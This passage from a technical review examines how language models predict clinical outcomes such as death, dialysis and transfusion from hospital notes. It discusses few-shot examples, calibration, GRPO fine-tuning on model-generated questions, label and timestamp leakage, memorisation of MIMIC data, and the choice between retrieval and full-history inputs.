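With the note alone and a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts six deaths, four of them wrongly. Adding examples to the prompt brings most scores below 0.5 and raises accuracy to 80%, although one patient who died now ranks below three survivors. Raising the threshold to 0.95 on the original scores does even better, and AUROC stays at 0.94 because the order of the patients doesn't change.

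Zhan and colleagues did the same with real scores. For each cancer, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy in the development set and applied it to the test set. This was more accurate than showing the model similar examples for all 11 cancers. Both methods need labelled patients. Setting the threshold at the average score for each cancer, which needs no labels, left accuracy at 74.7%.

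However, the fitted thresholds are a poor guide to care. They were all 0.998 or higher, so the model predicted death only when its estimated probability was close to 1. The averages in the table imply that, at a threshold of 0.5, the model identified roughly three quarters of the deaths with the matched prompt and about half with similar examples. With the fitted thresholds, it identified about a third. A team that wants to arrange early palliative care would probably accept more false alarms to find more of the patients who will die.

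When deaths are rare, a model can achieve high accuracy by predicting survival. Predicting survival for every patient would have been right 83.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model was with similar patients in its prompt.

Examples did improve the Brier score, from 0.227 to 0.144. But giving every patient the average death rate for their cancer would have scored about 0.13, so the model's predictions were still unsuitable as probabilities.

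Other models have the same problem. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 31 datasets. The models' scores were often consistently too high or too low for a task, even when they ranked cases well. Using data from local patients to correct the scores, as Lee and colleagues did for MedJev, addresses this problem.

### How the examples change the answer

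The retrieval worked reasonably well. Similar patients shared the new patient's type of admission 43% of the time, compared with 24% for random patients. Using the share of the five similar patients who died as a risk score, without a language model, gave an AUROC of 0.72.

The patient's own discharge summary was much more informative, at 0.86. To see how the model combined the two sources, Zhan and colleagues fitted this equation within each cancer:

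*z*(with examples) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *z*(note alone) + *β*₂ × *d* + error

Here *z* is the model's log-odds of death, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *d* is the number of deaths among the five examples. The team measured each variable in standard deviations to make the weights comparable. If the examples had no influence, *β*₁ would be 1 and *β*₂ would be 0.

With similar patients, *β*₁ was 0.55 and *β*₂ was 0.43, so the model's answer depended much less on the patient's own note and a good deal on how many of the examples had died. Some of the dependence on deaths could be legitimate, because high-risk patients tend to have neighbours who died. With random patients, the number of deaths is unrelated to the new patient, yet *β*₂ was still 0.17, so more deaths among the examples pushed the answer towards death.

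This explains why both kinds of example make predictions worse. Random outcomes add noise to a good estimate, and similar patients' outcomes add a real but weaker signal.

Prompt length might also contribute, since the patient's own note made up only about a sixth of the full few-shot prompt. Testing a prompt padded with text that contained no outcomes would have helped separate the two explanations, but the team did not do this.

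Length and death counts cannot fully explain the results. On the development set, the team also tried adding random patients, chosen so that as many had died as among the similar patients. The random patients beat the similar ones by 0.019 overall and did better for every cancer. Notes that closely resemble the patient's own may therefore slightly hinder prediction, although the team did not repeat this comparison on the test set.

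Much of the lost information seems to have still been available in the model's internal state. Just before answering, the model represents the whole prompt as a list of numbers. The team trained a logistic regression on those numbers, using several thousand patients with known outcomes. With similar examples in the prompt, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.845 on the development set, compared with 0.795 for the model's own answer. Some of the difference may come from information about the examples, which those numbers also represent.

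Labelled patients were more useful for training classifiers than as examples in the prompt. On the test set, a regression on the model's internal state, with no examples in the prompt, scored 0.868, slightly above the model's zero-shot answer at 0.858. Simpler classifiers trained on 264 to 1,733 patients per cancer also beat the prompt with similar patients, scoring 0.831 with word counts and 0.855 with embeddings.

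### Shortened summaries and hospice discharges

The team kept only the first 2,000 and last 1,000 tokens of long summaries, for both the examples and the new patient. The share of summaries shortened ranged from 37% for breast cancer to 66% for non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

The end of a summary may not cover the hospital course, though they expected it to cover both that and the discharge destination. *CliniBench* lists the hospital course in a MIMIC-IV summary before the discharge drugs, diagnoses, instructions and follow-up plans. In a long summary, these later sections could fill most of the final 1,000 tokens, leaving the hospital course in the part that is cut.

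The rule also removes a different part of the note from the one Zheng and colleagues found least useful for predicting readmission. The least useful part was roughly 20% to 50% of the way through, but in a 4,000-token summary the rule removes the text between 50% and 75%.

Retrieval used the full text, but the language model received only shortened notes, so the software might choose a past patient because of a passage the model never received. The summarisation experiment does not solve this problem, because the team wrote the summaries from the shortened notes. They did not try other ways of shortening, so the effect of the shortening rule on the results is unknown.

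Keeping the end of the note preserved one very strong clue, discharge to hospice. In nine of the 11 cancer groups, 85% to 91% of patients discharged to hospice died within 90 days, compared with 69% for breast cancer and 50% for brain tumours. Using this clue is not leakage, but these patients make the note alone look highly predictive and leave little room for the examples to improve predictions.

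Zhan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the 176 test records of patients discharged to hospice, 149 of whom had died within 90 days.

| AUROC comparison | All patients | Without hospice discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Similar minus random examples | +0.006 | +0.005 |
| Similar examples minus note alone | −0.034 | −0.039 |
| Random examples minus note alone | −0.043 | −0.047 |

Predictions from the note alone ranked patients less accurately (mean AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.840), but adding examples did not help any more than before. The remaining summaries could still contain other direct statements about prognosis, such as a decision to stop active treatment.

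### Where similar patients might help

The original glioma result may still be right despite the replication. It came from a different task, predicting survival beyond 14 months from notes written in the first 180 days, and the patient's own notes may be less informative for that task. About 39% of the glioma patients lived that long, so five neighbours would usually include both outcomes. For the smaller Llama model, the majority outcome among the neighbours was right 65% of the time, and the model's prediction from full notes 65.7%. Combining two sources is more likely to help when they are about equally accurate. Testing random examples on the original patients would show whether the neighbours' similarity mattered.

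Adding similar patients to the prompt helped in *CliniBench*, where the task was to list a patient's discharge diagnoses from the admission note. The results below are for Qwen2-72B on hospital-wide admissions. Mean average precision is higher when correct diagnoses appear nearer the top of the list.

| Examples in the prompt | Mean average precision | Main diagnosis found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 51.6% |
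| Five random patients | 17.8% | 41.6% |
| Five patients with similar wording in their notes | 22.0% | 53.0% |

Each example in this task lists ten or more diagnoses out of over a thousand possible codes, so it gives the model much more information than a single "survived" or "died". Some of those diagnoses may also apply to the new patient. Examples also show the model how to phrase its answers. The share of its diagnoses that exactly matched an official description rose from 5% without examples to 63% with five. The model can learn phrasing from random patients too, so the advantage of similar patients probably comes from their diagnoses.

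*Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides less clear evidence. Its system gives GPT-4o-mini five similar patients, along with passages from the patient's notes and likely paths of disease. Without the similar patients, the system predicted 50% of the deaths in MIMIC-III, down from 71%. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for death and survival, fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

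That comparison sets five similar patients against none, so it can't show whether similarity matters or whether any examples would have the same effect. The model also answers only yes or no, so there are no scores for checking how well it ranks patients. Jeon and colleagues did compare three ways of finding similar patients in MIMIC-IV, and macro F1 for predicting death stayed between 0.879 and 0.883.

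## Training a model to forecast events in intensive care

Training a model on past patients requires labels for their outcomes. Labels for death and readmission are easy to get because hospitals record both. Other events, such as the start of dialysis, usually each need their own labelled dataset. Turtel and colleagues at the company Lightning Rod Labs avoided this by having one language model turn patients' notes into questions and answers, then training a second model on those questions and answers.

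### From notes to questions

For each MIMIC-III admission, the team put the free-text notes in chronological order and picked one random moment before discharge. They used the notes from before that moment as input and the later notes only to establish what happened.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, read the earlier notes and wrote roughly ten questions about events that could plausibly follow, such as whether the patient would start a vasopressor, need dialysis or a breathing tube, have a sputum culture that grew a harmful organism, or die in hospital. In a separate step, Gemini read the later notes and answered each question yes or no. The team discarded the questions Gemini could not answer.

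Gemini wrote the questions without seeing the later notes, so it could not choose questions to fit the outcome. If the notes had shown that a patient later bled, Gemini might have written questions about transfusion mainly for patients who received one.

The finished dataset has 6,900 questions from 702 admissions, an average of 9.8 per admission. A quarter of the answers are yes. The team kept 500 questions for testing, from patients who do not appear in the training data.

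Each admission needed at least nine notes to be included. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (2024) reports a median of about 14 notes per MIMIC-III patient and a lower quartile of seven, so this rule excludes more than a quarter of patients. Many probably had short stays, and some will have died soon after arrival.

The questions also cover the whole remaining stay, which might be six hours or three weeks, instead of a fixed period. A patient who stays three more weeks has far more time in which to need a transfusion, so the model has to estimate the length of the remaining stay as well as the risk.

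### Low-rank adaptation

The model they trained is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. Most of these parameters sit in large grids of numbers known as weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. The team used a rank of 32, so *B* would have 4,000 rows and 32 columns, and *A* would have 32 rows and 4,000 columns. Together they would hold 256,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as *W*. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which takes much less memory than changing the whole model. Researchers call the set of corrections an adapter.

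### The log score

For each question, the model writes out its reasoning and then a probability *p*. Its reward is the log score:

reward = *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

As before, *y* is the outcome (1 or 0). The reward is never positive, and values closer to zero are better.

| Predicted probability | Reward if the event occurs | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
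| 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Raising a forecast from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the score if the event occurs and subtracts 2.30 if it doesn't. High confidence therefore improves the average score only when the model is nearly always right.

The model's average score is highest when it predicts the true probability. If 30% of similar patients need dialysis, a prediction of 0.3 scores −0.61 on average, compared with −0.76 for a prediction of 0.1 and −0.79 for a prediction of 0.6.

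### Learning from four answers

Some questions are much harder than others, so the reward for a single answer is a poor measure of its quality. The team therefore had the model answer each question four times and compared the answers with one another. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

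Suppose the question is whether a patient will need a breathing tube, and the patient later needs one. The average reward for the four answers below is −0.89.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.72 |
| 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | +0.20 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.54 |

Training then makes the last two answers more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them, and the first two less likely. If the patient had not needed a tube, training would have done the opposite. Each patient's outcome moves the prediction towards 0 or 1, but over many similar patients these adjustments balance when the prediction is near the share who had the event.

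The reward depends only on the final probability, so nothing in training checks whether the reasoning is medically sound.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) earlier applied the same method to news events. On human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the method cut Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179.

### Results on 500 questions

The results for the hospital questions are below. The constant guess gives every question a probability of 24.8%, the share of yes answers in the training data.

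| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Events in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.1996 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 0.1994 | 0.1269 | 0.699 | 32 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 0.1457 | 0.0422 | 0.795 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.1453 | 0.0398 | 0.799 | 42 |

The last column counts the yes answers among the 50 questions to which each model gave the highest probabilities. Turtel and colleagues report the event rate among those 50 as a ratio to the overall event rate. Their ratios can be converted into counts because the constant guess's scores imply that 137 of the 500 answers were yes.

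Before training, gpt-oss-120b ranked the questions moderately well but gave poor probabilities. Of the 50 questions it rated most likely to have a yes answer, 32 did, while a random 50 would contain about 14. Its Brier score, however, was almost the same as that of the constant guess. Lightning Rod's conclusion, in a post about the study, that the untrained model "adds no predictive value" is too harsh given how well it ranked the questions.

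Correcting the probabilities alone, as Lee and colleagues did for MedJev, would have removed some of the untrained model's error. An average gap of 0.127 between predictions and outcomes adds at least 0.127², or 0.016, to the Brier score. Removing that gap would have lowered the untrained model's score to roughly 0.18, still well above 0.145. Such a correction also leaves the ranking of predictions unchanged, whereas training raised AUROC by 0.10, so the model learned more than to lower its estimates.

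Gemini also compared the written reasoning of the trained and untrained models on 50 questions, with the models' identities hidden. It rated the trained model's reasoning as better in 84% of cases. But the trained model wrote in more detail, which may have influenced the ratings, and no clinician reviewed the answers.

### The lead over GPT-5

Turtel and colleagues say the trained model slightly outperforms GPT-5, but they give no confidence intervals. The differences are 0.0004 in Brier score, 0.004 in AUROC and one event among the top 50.

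With 137 events in 500 questions, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.024, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.85. Because the two models were tested on the same questions, the difference between their scores is more certain than either score. Even so, a lead of 0.004 could be distinguished from chance only if its standard error were below about 0.002.

The questions are not independent either. At 9.8 questions per admission, 500 questions come from only about 50 admissions. If one patient deteriorates, the answers on vasopressors, ventilation and death may all turn out to be yes. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent questions is

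*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the number per admission and *ρ* is the correlation between answers for the same patient. With a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 500 questions carry as much information as 266 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.024 to 0.033.

On this evidence, the trained model and GPT-5 are therefore tied. The trained model beat the untrained one by a much larger margin, and that gain is probably real. An open model that matches GPT-5 is still useful to a hospital, which can run it on its own machines and keep its records there. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the result doesn't show how the trained model compares with the leading models of late 2026.

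It is also unclear how the team chose the version of the model they tested. They say they selected it on "validation performance" but list only training and test questions. If they had used the test questions to choose, the scores would be too high. The tested version comes from step 200, which at 32 questions per step is exactly one pass through the 6,400 training questions. The team may simply have stopped there, as they seem to have done in *Future-as-Label*, where 160 steps of 32 questions make one pass through the 5,120 training questions.

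### Whether reinforcement learning was necessary

Turtel and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels, so it is unclear how much the reward method itself contributed. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on coded MIMIC-IV records.

The model has 9 million parameters and generates possible continuations of a patient's record. To predict readmission within 30 days, it generates 20 continuations and counts how many contain a new admission. During training, each continuation received a reward of 1 if its outcome matched the real one and 0 otherwise.

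| Training for readmission | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.739 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier | 0.749 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 0.746 |
| Reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.752 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning, even though the team had 140,466 training examples for this task. The same may hold for gpt-oss-120b, although a model that reasons in words before it answers could benefit more from reinforcement learning.

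GRPO also improved calibration, reducing expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.082 to 0.033. This is a little surprising, because an all-or-nothing reward favours always generating the likelier outcome. The log score suits probabilities better because it doesn't favour this.

Xiao and colleagues also handled missing outcomes more carefully. If a record showed no readmission but ended before the 30 days were up, they left the case out of training instead of assuming the patient wasn't readmitted.

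### Different events in one score

Every score for gpt-oss-120b combines all types of question. Some events are much more common than others in intensive care, so a model can score well by recognising which types are usually answered yes, even if it learns nothing about the patient.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about transfusion, 45 with a yes answer, and 100 about death, five with a yes answer. A model that ignores the notes and always predicts 0.45 for transfusion and 0.05 for death gets these scores:

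| | Notes ignored | gpt-oss-120b, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 25% | 27% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.148 | 0.145 |

This mix is invented and probably more extreme than the real one, but it shows that the constant guess is too weak a baseline. A better baseline would give each question the rate for its type in the training data. Turtel and colleagues do not report that baseline or results by type of event. The same question writer produced the training and test questions, so the model could easily have learned these rates.

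### The 16,000-token limit

Turtel and colleagues keep only the latest 16,000 tokens of each record, although gpt-oss-120b accepts about 130,000. They do not report how many records lost text, whether those patients' outcomes were harder to predict, or how another truncation rule would have performed.

Other work on MIMIC-III gives a rough idea of how many tokens a stay contains. *Modelling Temporal Document Sequences for Clinical ICD Coding* (Ng, Santos and Rei, 2023) reports an average of 21,916, about twice the figure from Hsu and colleagues. Most of the difference probably comes from how each team defines a token, since Ng and colleagues' stays average 10,442 words. They split each note into pieces of up to 512 tokens, and 45% of stays had more than 32 pieces. Thirty-two full pieces hold about 16,000 tokens, but many pieces are not full.

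The notes build up quickly at first. Hernandez Caralt, Ng and Rei (2024), in *Continuous Predictive Modeling of Clinical Notes and ICD Codes*, counted an average of 17.9 such pieces by day 2, 27.6 by day 5 and 35.8 by day 13. The count varies widely between patients, so some pass 32 within two days.

The 16,000-token limit probably affected a sizeable minority of the admissions, mostly those with long stays. At the average length given in *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification*, about eight physician's notes would fill it. The nine-note minimum increases the number of records that exceed the limit, but predicting at a random time reduces it, because part of the record has not yet been written.

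Losing the oldest notes matters more for some questions than for others.

| Question | What recent notes often show | What an early note might add |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | Falling blood pressure | Long-term steroids, a weak heart |
| Breathing tube | Rising oxygen needs | An order not to intubate |
| Dialysis | Low urine output, rising creatinine | Regular dialysis before admission |
| Transfusion | Bleeding, falling haemoglobin | Refusal of blood products |
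| Positive sputum culture | Fever, more sputum | The same bacteria in an earlier culture |
| Death in hospital | Failing organs | Widespread cancer |

The rule is reasonable for vasopressors, because last night's blood pressure is usually more informative than the admission note. But an early fact can almost determine the prediction for dialysis, since a patient who had it three times a week before admission will almost certainly have it again in hospital. A patient who refuses blood products is also very unlikely to receive a transfusion, however low the haemoglobin falls.

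Doctors repeat many of these facts in each day's progress note, so the input may still contain them. The facts most likely to be missing are those that someone wrote down only once, such as the name of a drug the patient takes at home or a comment from a relative.

The question can also reveal information from the missing notes. The team describes the 16,000-token limit only for the predicting model. If Gemini had the whole earlier record, it might ask about dialysis because of kidney disease that only the admission note mentions. The predicting model would not receive that note, but the question would hint at a kidney problem. In a hospital, a doctor who picks the question might supply a similar hint, but software that asks the same questions about every patient would not.

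### Labels from later notes

Gemini answered "yes" if the later notes contained enough evidence of the event. An event that nobody recorded therefore counts as absent, unless the team discarded the question. It is unclear from the description how Gemini distinguished a "no" from a question it could not answer.

If later notes omit one event in ten, patients with a true risk of 30% would have a yes label only 27% of the time. A model could match the labels perfectly and still underestimate the risk. The ECE of 0.040 measures agreement with Gemini's labels, which may differ from what happened to the patients.

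Gemini could also count an earlier event as a later one, because the later notes include the discharge summary, which covers the whole stay. If a patient receives blood on day 2 and the prediction time is day 4, the summary might record only that she "received two units of red cells", without a date. Gemini could count this as a transfusion after day 4 and answer yes. The input already mentions the transfusion, so the model would learn to predict events that had already happened.

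Gemini also labelled both the training and test questions. If it tends to misread a certain kind of note, the trained model can learn to predict the misreading and score higher on the test as a result. GPT-5 had no chance to learn these errors, and this advantage could easily account for the trained model's tiny lead.

The team could have checked many of the labels against the structured record. According to MIMIC's *Time types*, the database gives start and end times for infusions, including vasopressors, and a time of death for patients who die in hospital. Comparing the two on even a few hundred questions would show how often Gemini's labels are wrong. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that labels and event times may contain errors and call for a more rigorous audit.

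They also acknowledge that all the patients came from one hospital, so the model may have learned that hospital's habits in using vasopressors and breathing tubes.

### Notes without a clock time

The method depends on knowing which notes came before the prediction time. MIMIC's *The noteevents table* lists three types of note that have a date but never a clock time: discharge summaries, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). The database adds 00:00:00 to the date as a placeholder, which does not mean that staff wrote the note at midnight.

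If software takes that value literally, it moves every such note to the start of the day. Suppose the prediction time is 9 a.m. and a patient has an echocardiogram at 3 p.m. that shows a failing heart. The software would place the report at midnight, nine hours before the prediction, and include it in the input.

The problem would be worse with a discharge summary. If a patient leaves at 2 p.m. and the prediction time is 10 a.m. that day, the summary's apparent time of midnight would place it before the prediction. Turtel and colleagues withheld discharge information from the input, which should prevent this. They don't explain how they placed electrocardiograms and echocardiograms in the timeline. They required at least nine "timestamped notes", so they may have left out notes without a clock time.

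The two heart tests make up about 12% of all notes in MIMIC-III but only about 2% of the words, so the effect on the overall results is probably small. The effect could be larger for questions about blood pressure and heart failure.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues set the missing times to noon. This shortens the largest possible leak but does not remove it, since a 3 p.m. scan would still appear three hours early. Treating such a note as available only from the end of its day would be safer, but would withhold some results that doctors already had. They also found nursing notes and further summaries dated after the discharge summary, so the discharge summary is not always the last document in a file sorted by time.

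MIMIC's chart time is the time a note or measurement refers to. Staff may save the entry hours later, so even a correct chart time can be earlier than the time the entry became available. MIMIC-III also records when staff saved most notes, though not radiology reports, and researchers could use that time instead.

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of including results before staff could read them, using MIMIC-IV, which records when radiology reports became available. The task was to name emergency patients' diagnoses at the moment of admission. Radiology reports became readable a median of 1.8 hours after their chart time. Restricting the input to reports and laboratory results that staff could already have read removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.546 to 0.512. A leak of an hour or two can noticeably raise scores when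 the prediction is made early in a stay.

### Exposure to MIMIC in pretraining

Thousands of published studies use MIMIC, and some of its text may have reached the pretraining data of commercial models. A model might then recall something about a test patient instead of predicting it. *Future-as-Label* guarded against this by using only events that happened after the model's training data ended. This is impossible with MIMIC-III because its notes are older than any of these models.

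Turtel and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the pretraining data of either GPT-5 or gpt-oss-120b, so either could include MIMIC-III.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of memorised text in newer models. They cut 200 radiology reports from MIMIC-IV in the middle of the findings, asked each model to continue them, and compared each continuation with the real text. As a control, they also compared it with another patient's report, because radiologists use many stock phrases.

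| Model | Ten-token sequences matching the real report | Matching another patient's report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2% | 0% |
| Nemotron-550B | 0% | 0% |

The longest match was twelve tokens, short enough that it could be a standard phrase. Li and colleagues conclude that the test doesn't prove memorisation but can't rule out that the model had seen the text before.

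Memorised outcomes are unlikely to explain much of the result for gpt-oss-120b. Before training, it did no better than a constant guess on Brier score, and it was then trained on patients who were not in the test. General familiarity with MIMIC is harder to rule out. A model trained on many papers about this hospital may have learned roughly how often its patients need dialysis, which would be less useful elsewhere. Lightning Rod makes a similar point about GPT-5 and argues that hospitals with less familiar patients should train their own models. The company sells model training, and the study did not test the claim on another hospital's records.

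### Foresight and the next medical concept

In earlier work, Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2022) also turned notes into timelines, but they trained their model, *Foresight*, to predict the next medical concept in a patient's timeline. They used software to find concepts such as diseases, drugs and procedures in the notes of 811,336 patients, then arranged each patient's concepts by day. The model's inputs held at most 256 concepts.

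*Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting* (Kraljevic, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Foresight 2, a larger language model fine-tuned on timelines from MIMIC-III, with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. When it predicted five disorders for each patient, at least one was correct for 90% of patients, compared with 65% for GPT-4-turbo.

That figure can't be compared with an AUROC of 0.80. A list of five disorders can include a correct one without showing how likely each is, while Turtel and colleagues' model gives a probability for an event the user chooses. Reducing notes to concepts saves space but loses detail. For example, "increasing work of breathing despite extra oxygen" might become a single concept for breathlessness.

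Grouping concepts by day partly avoids the problem of missing clock times, because the grouping needs only the date. But the model then cannot use the order of events within a day, which can matter a great deal in intensive care.

The first Foresight may also have leaked information about the future into its input. To reduce extraction errors, the team kept a concept only if it appeared at least twice in the patient's timeline. If "pneumonia" appeared only once before the prediction time, it had to appear again later. This would make recurring concepts easier to predict, and the model did predict them much better than new ones. Kraljevic and colleagues advise against using the model for clinical decisions because it reproduces past practice, which may differ from current guidelines.

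### Forecasting from case reports

In *Forecasting Clinical Risk from Textual Time Series* (2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), Noroozizadeh, Kumar and Weiss worked with published case reports instead of hospital notes. They used language models to turn more than 2,000 reports of sepsis into lists of events with times. Reports often describe events out of order. For example, a report might begin with a patient in shock and then go back to stomach pain twenty hours earlier.

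A model received the events up to some moment and had to predict which of the next eight events would happen within an hour, a day or a week. Fine-tuned encoders reached an F1 of up to 0.653 at predicting which would happen within a day, while the best prompted model reached 0.460. Larger generative models with a trained prediction layer did better than the encoders at predicting how long patients would survive.

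The task is easier than forecasting in a hospital in one respect, because all eight events happen and the model only has to judge when. Doctors also know the outcome when they choose which early details to include in a case report, so those details can hint at it even after later events are removed from the list.

The reports are public, so the models' pretraining data may have included them. To address this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues included RedPajama, a model whose developers had left the medical archive PubMed out of its training data. It scored 0.352 on the one-day question, while the other generative models that the team fine-tuned scored between 0.268 and 0.482. Exposure to the reports therefore does not seem to have been decisive.

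The team also removed random parts of each patient's history to imitate incomplete records. F1 fell substantially once more than 60% of the time points were gone, while the models' ability to put upcoming events in order barely changed. However, random gaps usually leave something from each stage of an illness, but a limit that keeps only the latest notes can remove the whole first week.

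## Recent notes, retrieved passages or the whole record

Under the 16,000-token limit, gpt-oss-120b receives only the latest notes, regardless of what the older ones contain. Retrieval instead searches the whole record for passages relevant to the question and gives the model only those. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* compared these two approaches and three others by asking four language models the same 1,000 questions.

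The histories come from MedLoCoMo, a benchmark of 100 patients whose records are synthetic conversations based on MIMIC-IV. An average history covers about 30 hospital admissions and 35,000 tokens. Of the 1,000 questions, 714 have answers in the history, and 286 rest on a false premise that the model should point out. The models are small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Five ways to fill the prompt

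The first method supplies the whole history, up to the limit of the model's context window. The other four supply at most 7,000 tokens, a fifth of the average history.

- **Recent text:** the latest admissions that fit the budget, or about six admissions of average length.
- **Retrieved passages:** software cuts the history into overlapping chunks, turns each chunk and the question into embeddings, and takes the most similar chunks until the budget runs out.
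- **Extracted facts:** a small language model first reads each admission and writes up to ten self-contained facts with dates. The software then ranks these facts in the same way as the chunks.
- **Passages and facts together:** the software takes items alternately from the two ranked lists.

The ranking uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For a question *q* and a chunk *c*:

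similarity = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|)

A value of 1 means the texts' vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. One question is why doctors withheld Coumadin, a blood thinner, after a procedure. The right chunk mentions both Coumadin and the risk of bleeding, so it ranks high.

Another language model, Gemma 4, marked the answers.

| Input | Answerable questions | Answerable, without Mistral | False premises |
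|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 44.8% | 57.4% | 14.8% |
| Recent text | 44.3% | 40.2% | 30.7% |
| Retrieved passages | 61.9% | 60.0% | 28.7% |
| Extracted facts | 50.2% | 47.7% | 33.5% |
| Passages and facts | 63.1% | 61.8% | 30.9% |

The first column greatly understates how well the models did with the whole history. Mistral-7B produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it received the whole history, and every failure counted as wrong. Without Mistral, the gap between the whole history and the combined method shrinks from 18 points to 4.

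Truncation explains part of the remaining gap. Qwen3-8B can read about 32,000 tokens, less than the median history of 34,000, so it lost text for more than half of the patients. The other two models have 128,000-token windows, which fit even the longest history. The table below separates questions about one admission from questions that span several.

| Model | One admission: whole history | One admission: passages and facts | Several admissions: whole history | Several admissions: passages and facts |
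|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 82.5% | 49.0% | 54.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.2% | 83.2% | 54.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.5% | 68.1% | 45.2% | 44.8% |

For the two models that could read the whole record, giving them selected passages instead improved answers to questions about one admission by about six points and made no real difference for questions about several admissions. A question about one admission often names a date or a drug that the search can match. To compare admissions or count how often something happened, the model needs passages from all of them, and the search may find only some.

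### How far back the evidence lies

Recent text works well unless the answer is in older text that doesn't fit within the budget. The last column below gives the best retrieval method for each model, which was passages alone for Mistral and the combined method for the others.

| Model | Recent text, evidence 0–2 admissions back | Recent text, evidence more than 20 back | Retrieval, evidence more than 20 back |
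|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.8% | 39.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3% | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.9% | 53.8% | 62.8% |

The scores in the first column all correspond to whole numbers out of 37, so the nearest group probably contains only 37 questions. Even so, the drop is too large to be due to chance.

The team also tested whether accuracy fell faster with distance for some methods than for others, and found no significant difference for most models and methods. The test assumed a steady decline, which may be why this result seems to contradict the table. With recent text, accuracy probably drops sharply at around six admissions back, where the budget runs out. Beyond that, it matters little whether the evidence is ten or thirty admissions back.

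Surprisingly, models still correctly answered at least a third of the questions about older parts of the record from recent text alone. Some of the answers may also appear in later admissions. Others are easy to guess. For example, bleeding is the usual reason to withhold a blood thinner.

The models also had to cite the text they relied on. With retrieved passages, the citations covered on average half of the admissions that contained the evidence, compared with 28% for the whole history and 11% for recent text.

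### When the record gives no answer

No method reliably got models to reject questions that the record did not support. On average, models rejected 14.8% of the false premises when given the whole history and 33.5% when given extracted facts. Mistral raises these averages. With extracted facts, it rejected 62.2% of the false premises, while Qwen rejected 18.5% and none of the 143 that spanned several admissions.

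Models given only recent text scored almost as well on these questions as models using retrieval, but that result may be misleading. A model with only a fifth of the history may classify an answer as missing when it is elsewhere in the record.

These results come from questions about the past, and synthetic conversations are probably tidier than hospital notes. Larger models might use the whole history better. A second language model gave the same mark as Gemma 4 on 79% of answers, and no clinician checked either model's marks, so differences of two or three points mean little. The ranking of methods varied between models on a benchmark of everyday conversations, where recent text was the best input for Mistral and the worst for the other three.

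### Text that fits but goes unused

The whole history contains every passage that retrieval can find, so a model that used its input perfectly would never do worse with it. In practice, irrelevant text competes with relevant text, because attention weights add up to 1. If one relevant token has a score of *s* and the other *n* − 1 tokens have a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is

e^*s* / (e^*s* + *n* − 1).

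With *s* = 8, the weight is 75% among 1,000 tokens but 8% among 35,000. Real models calculate many sets of weights and can learn larger differences in score, so this loss is not inevitable.

The position of information in the input can matter as well as the input's length. In 2024, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answering questions from several documents used information at the beginning and end of the input better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

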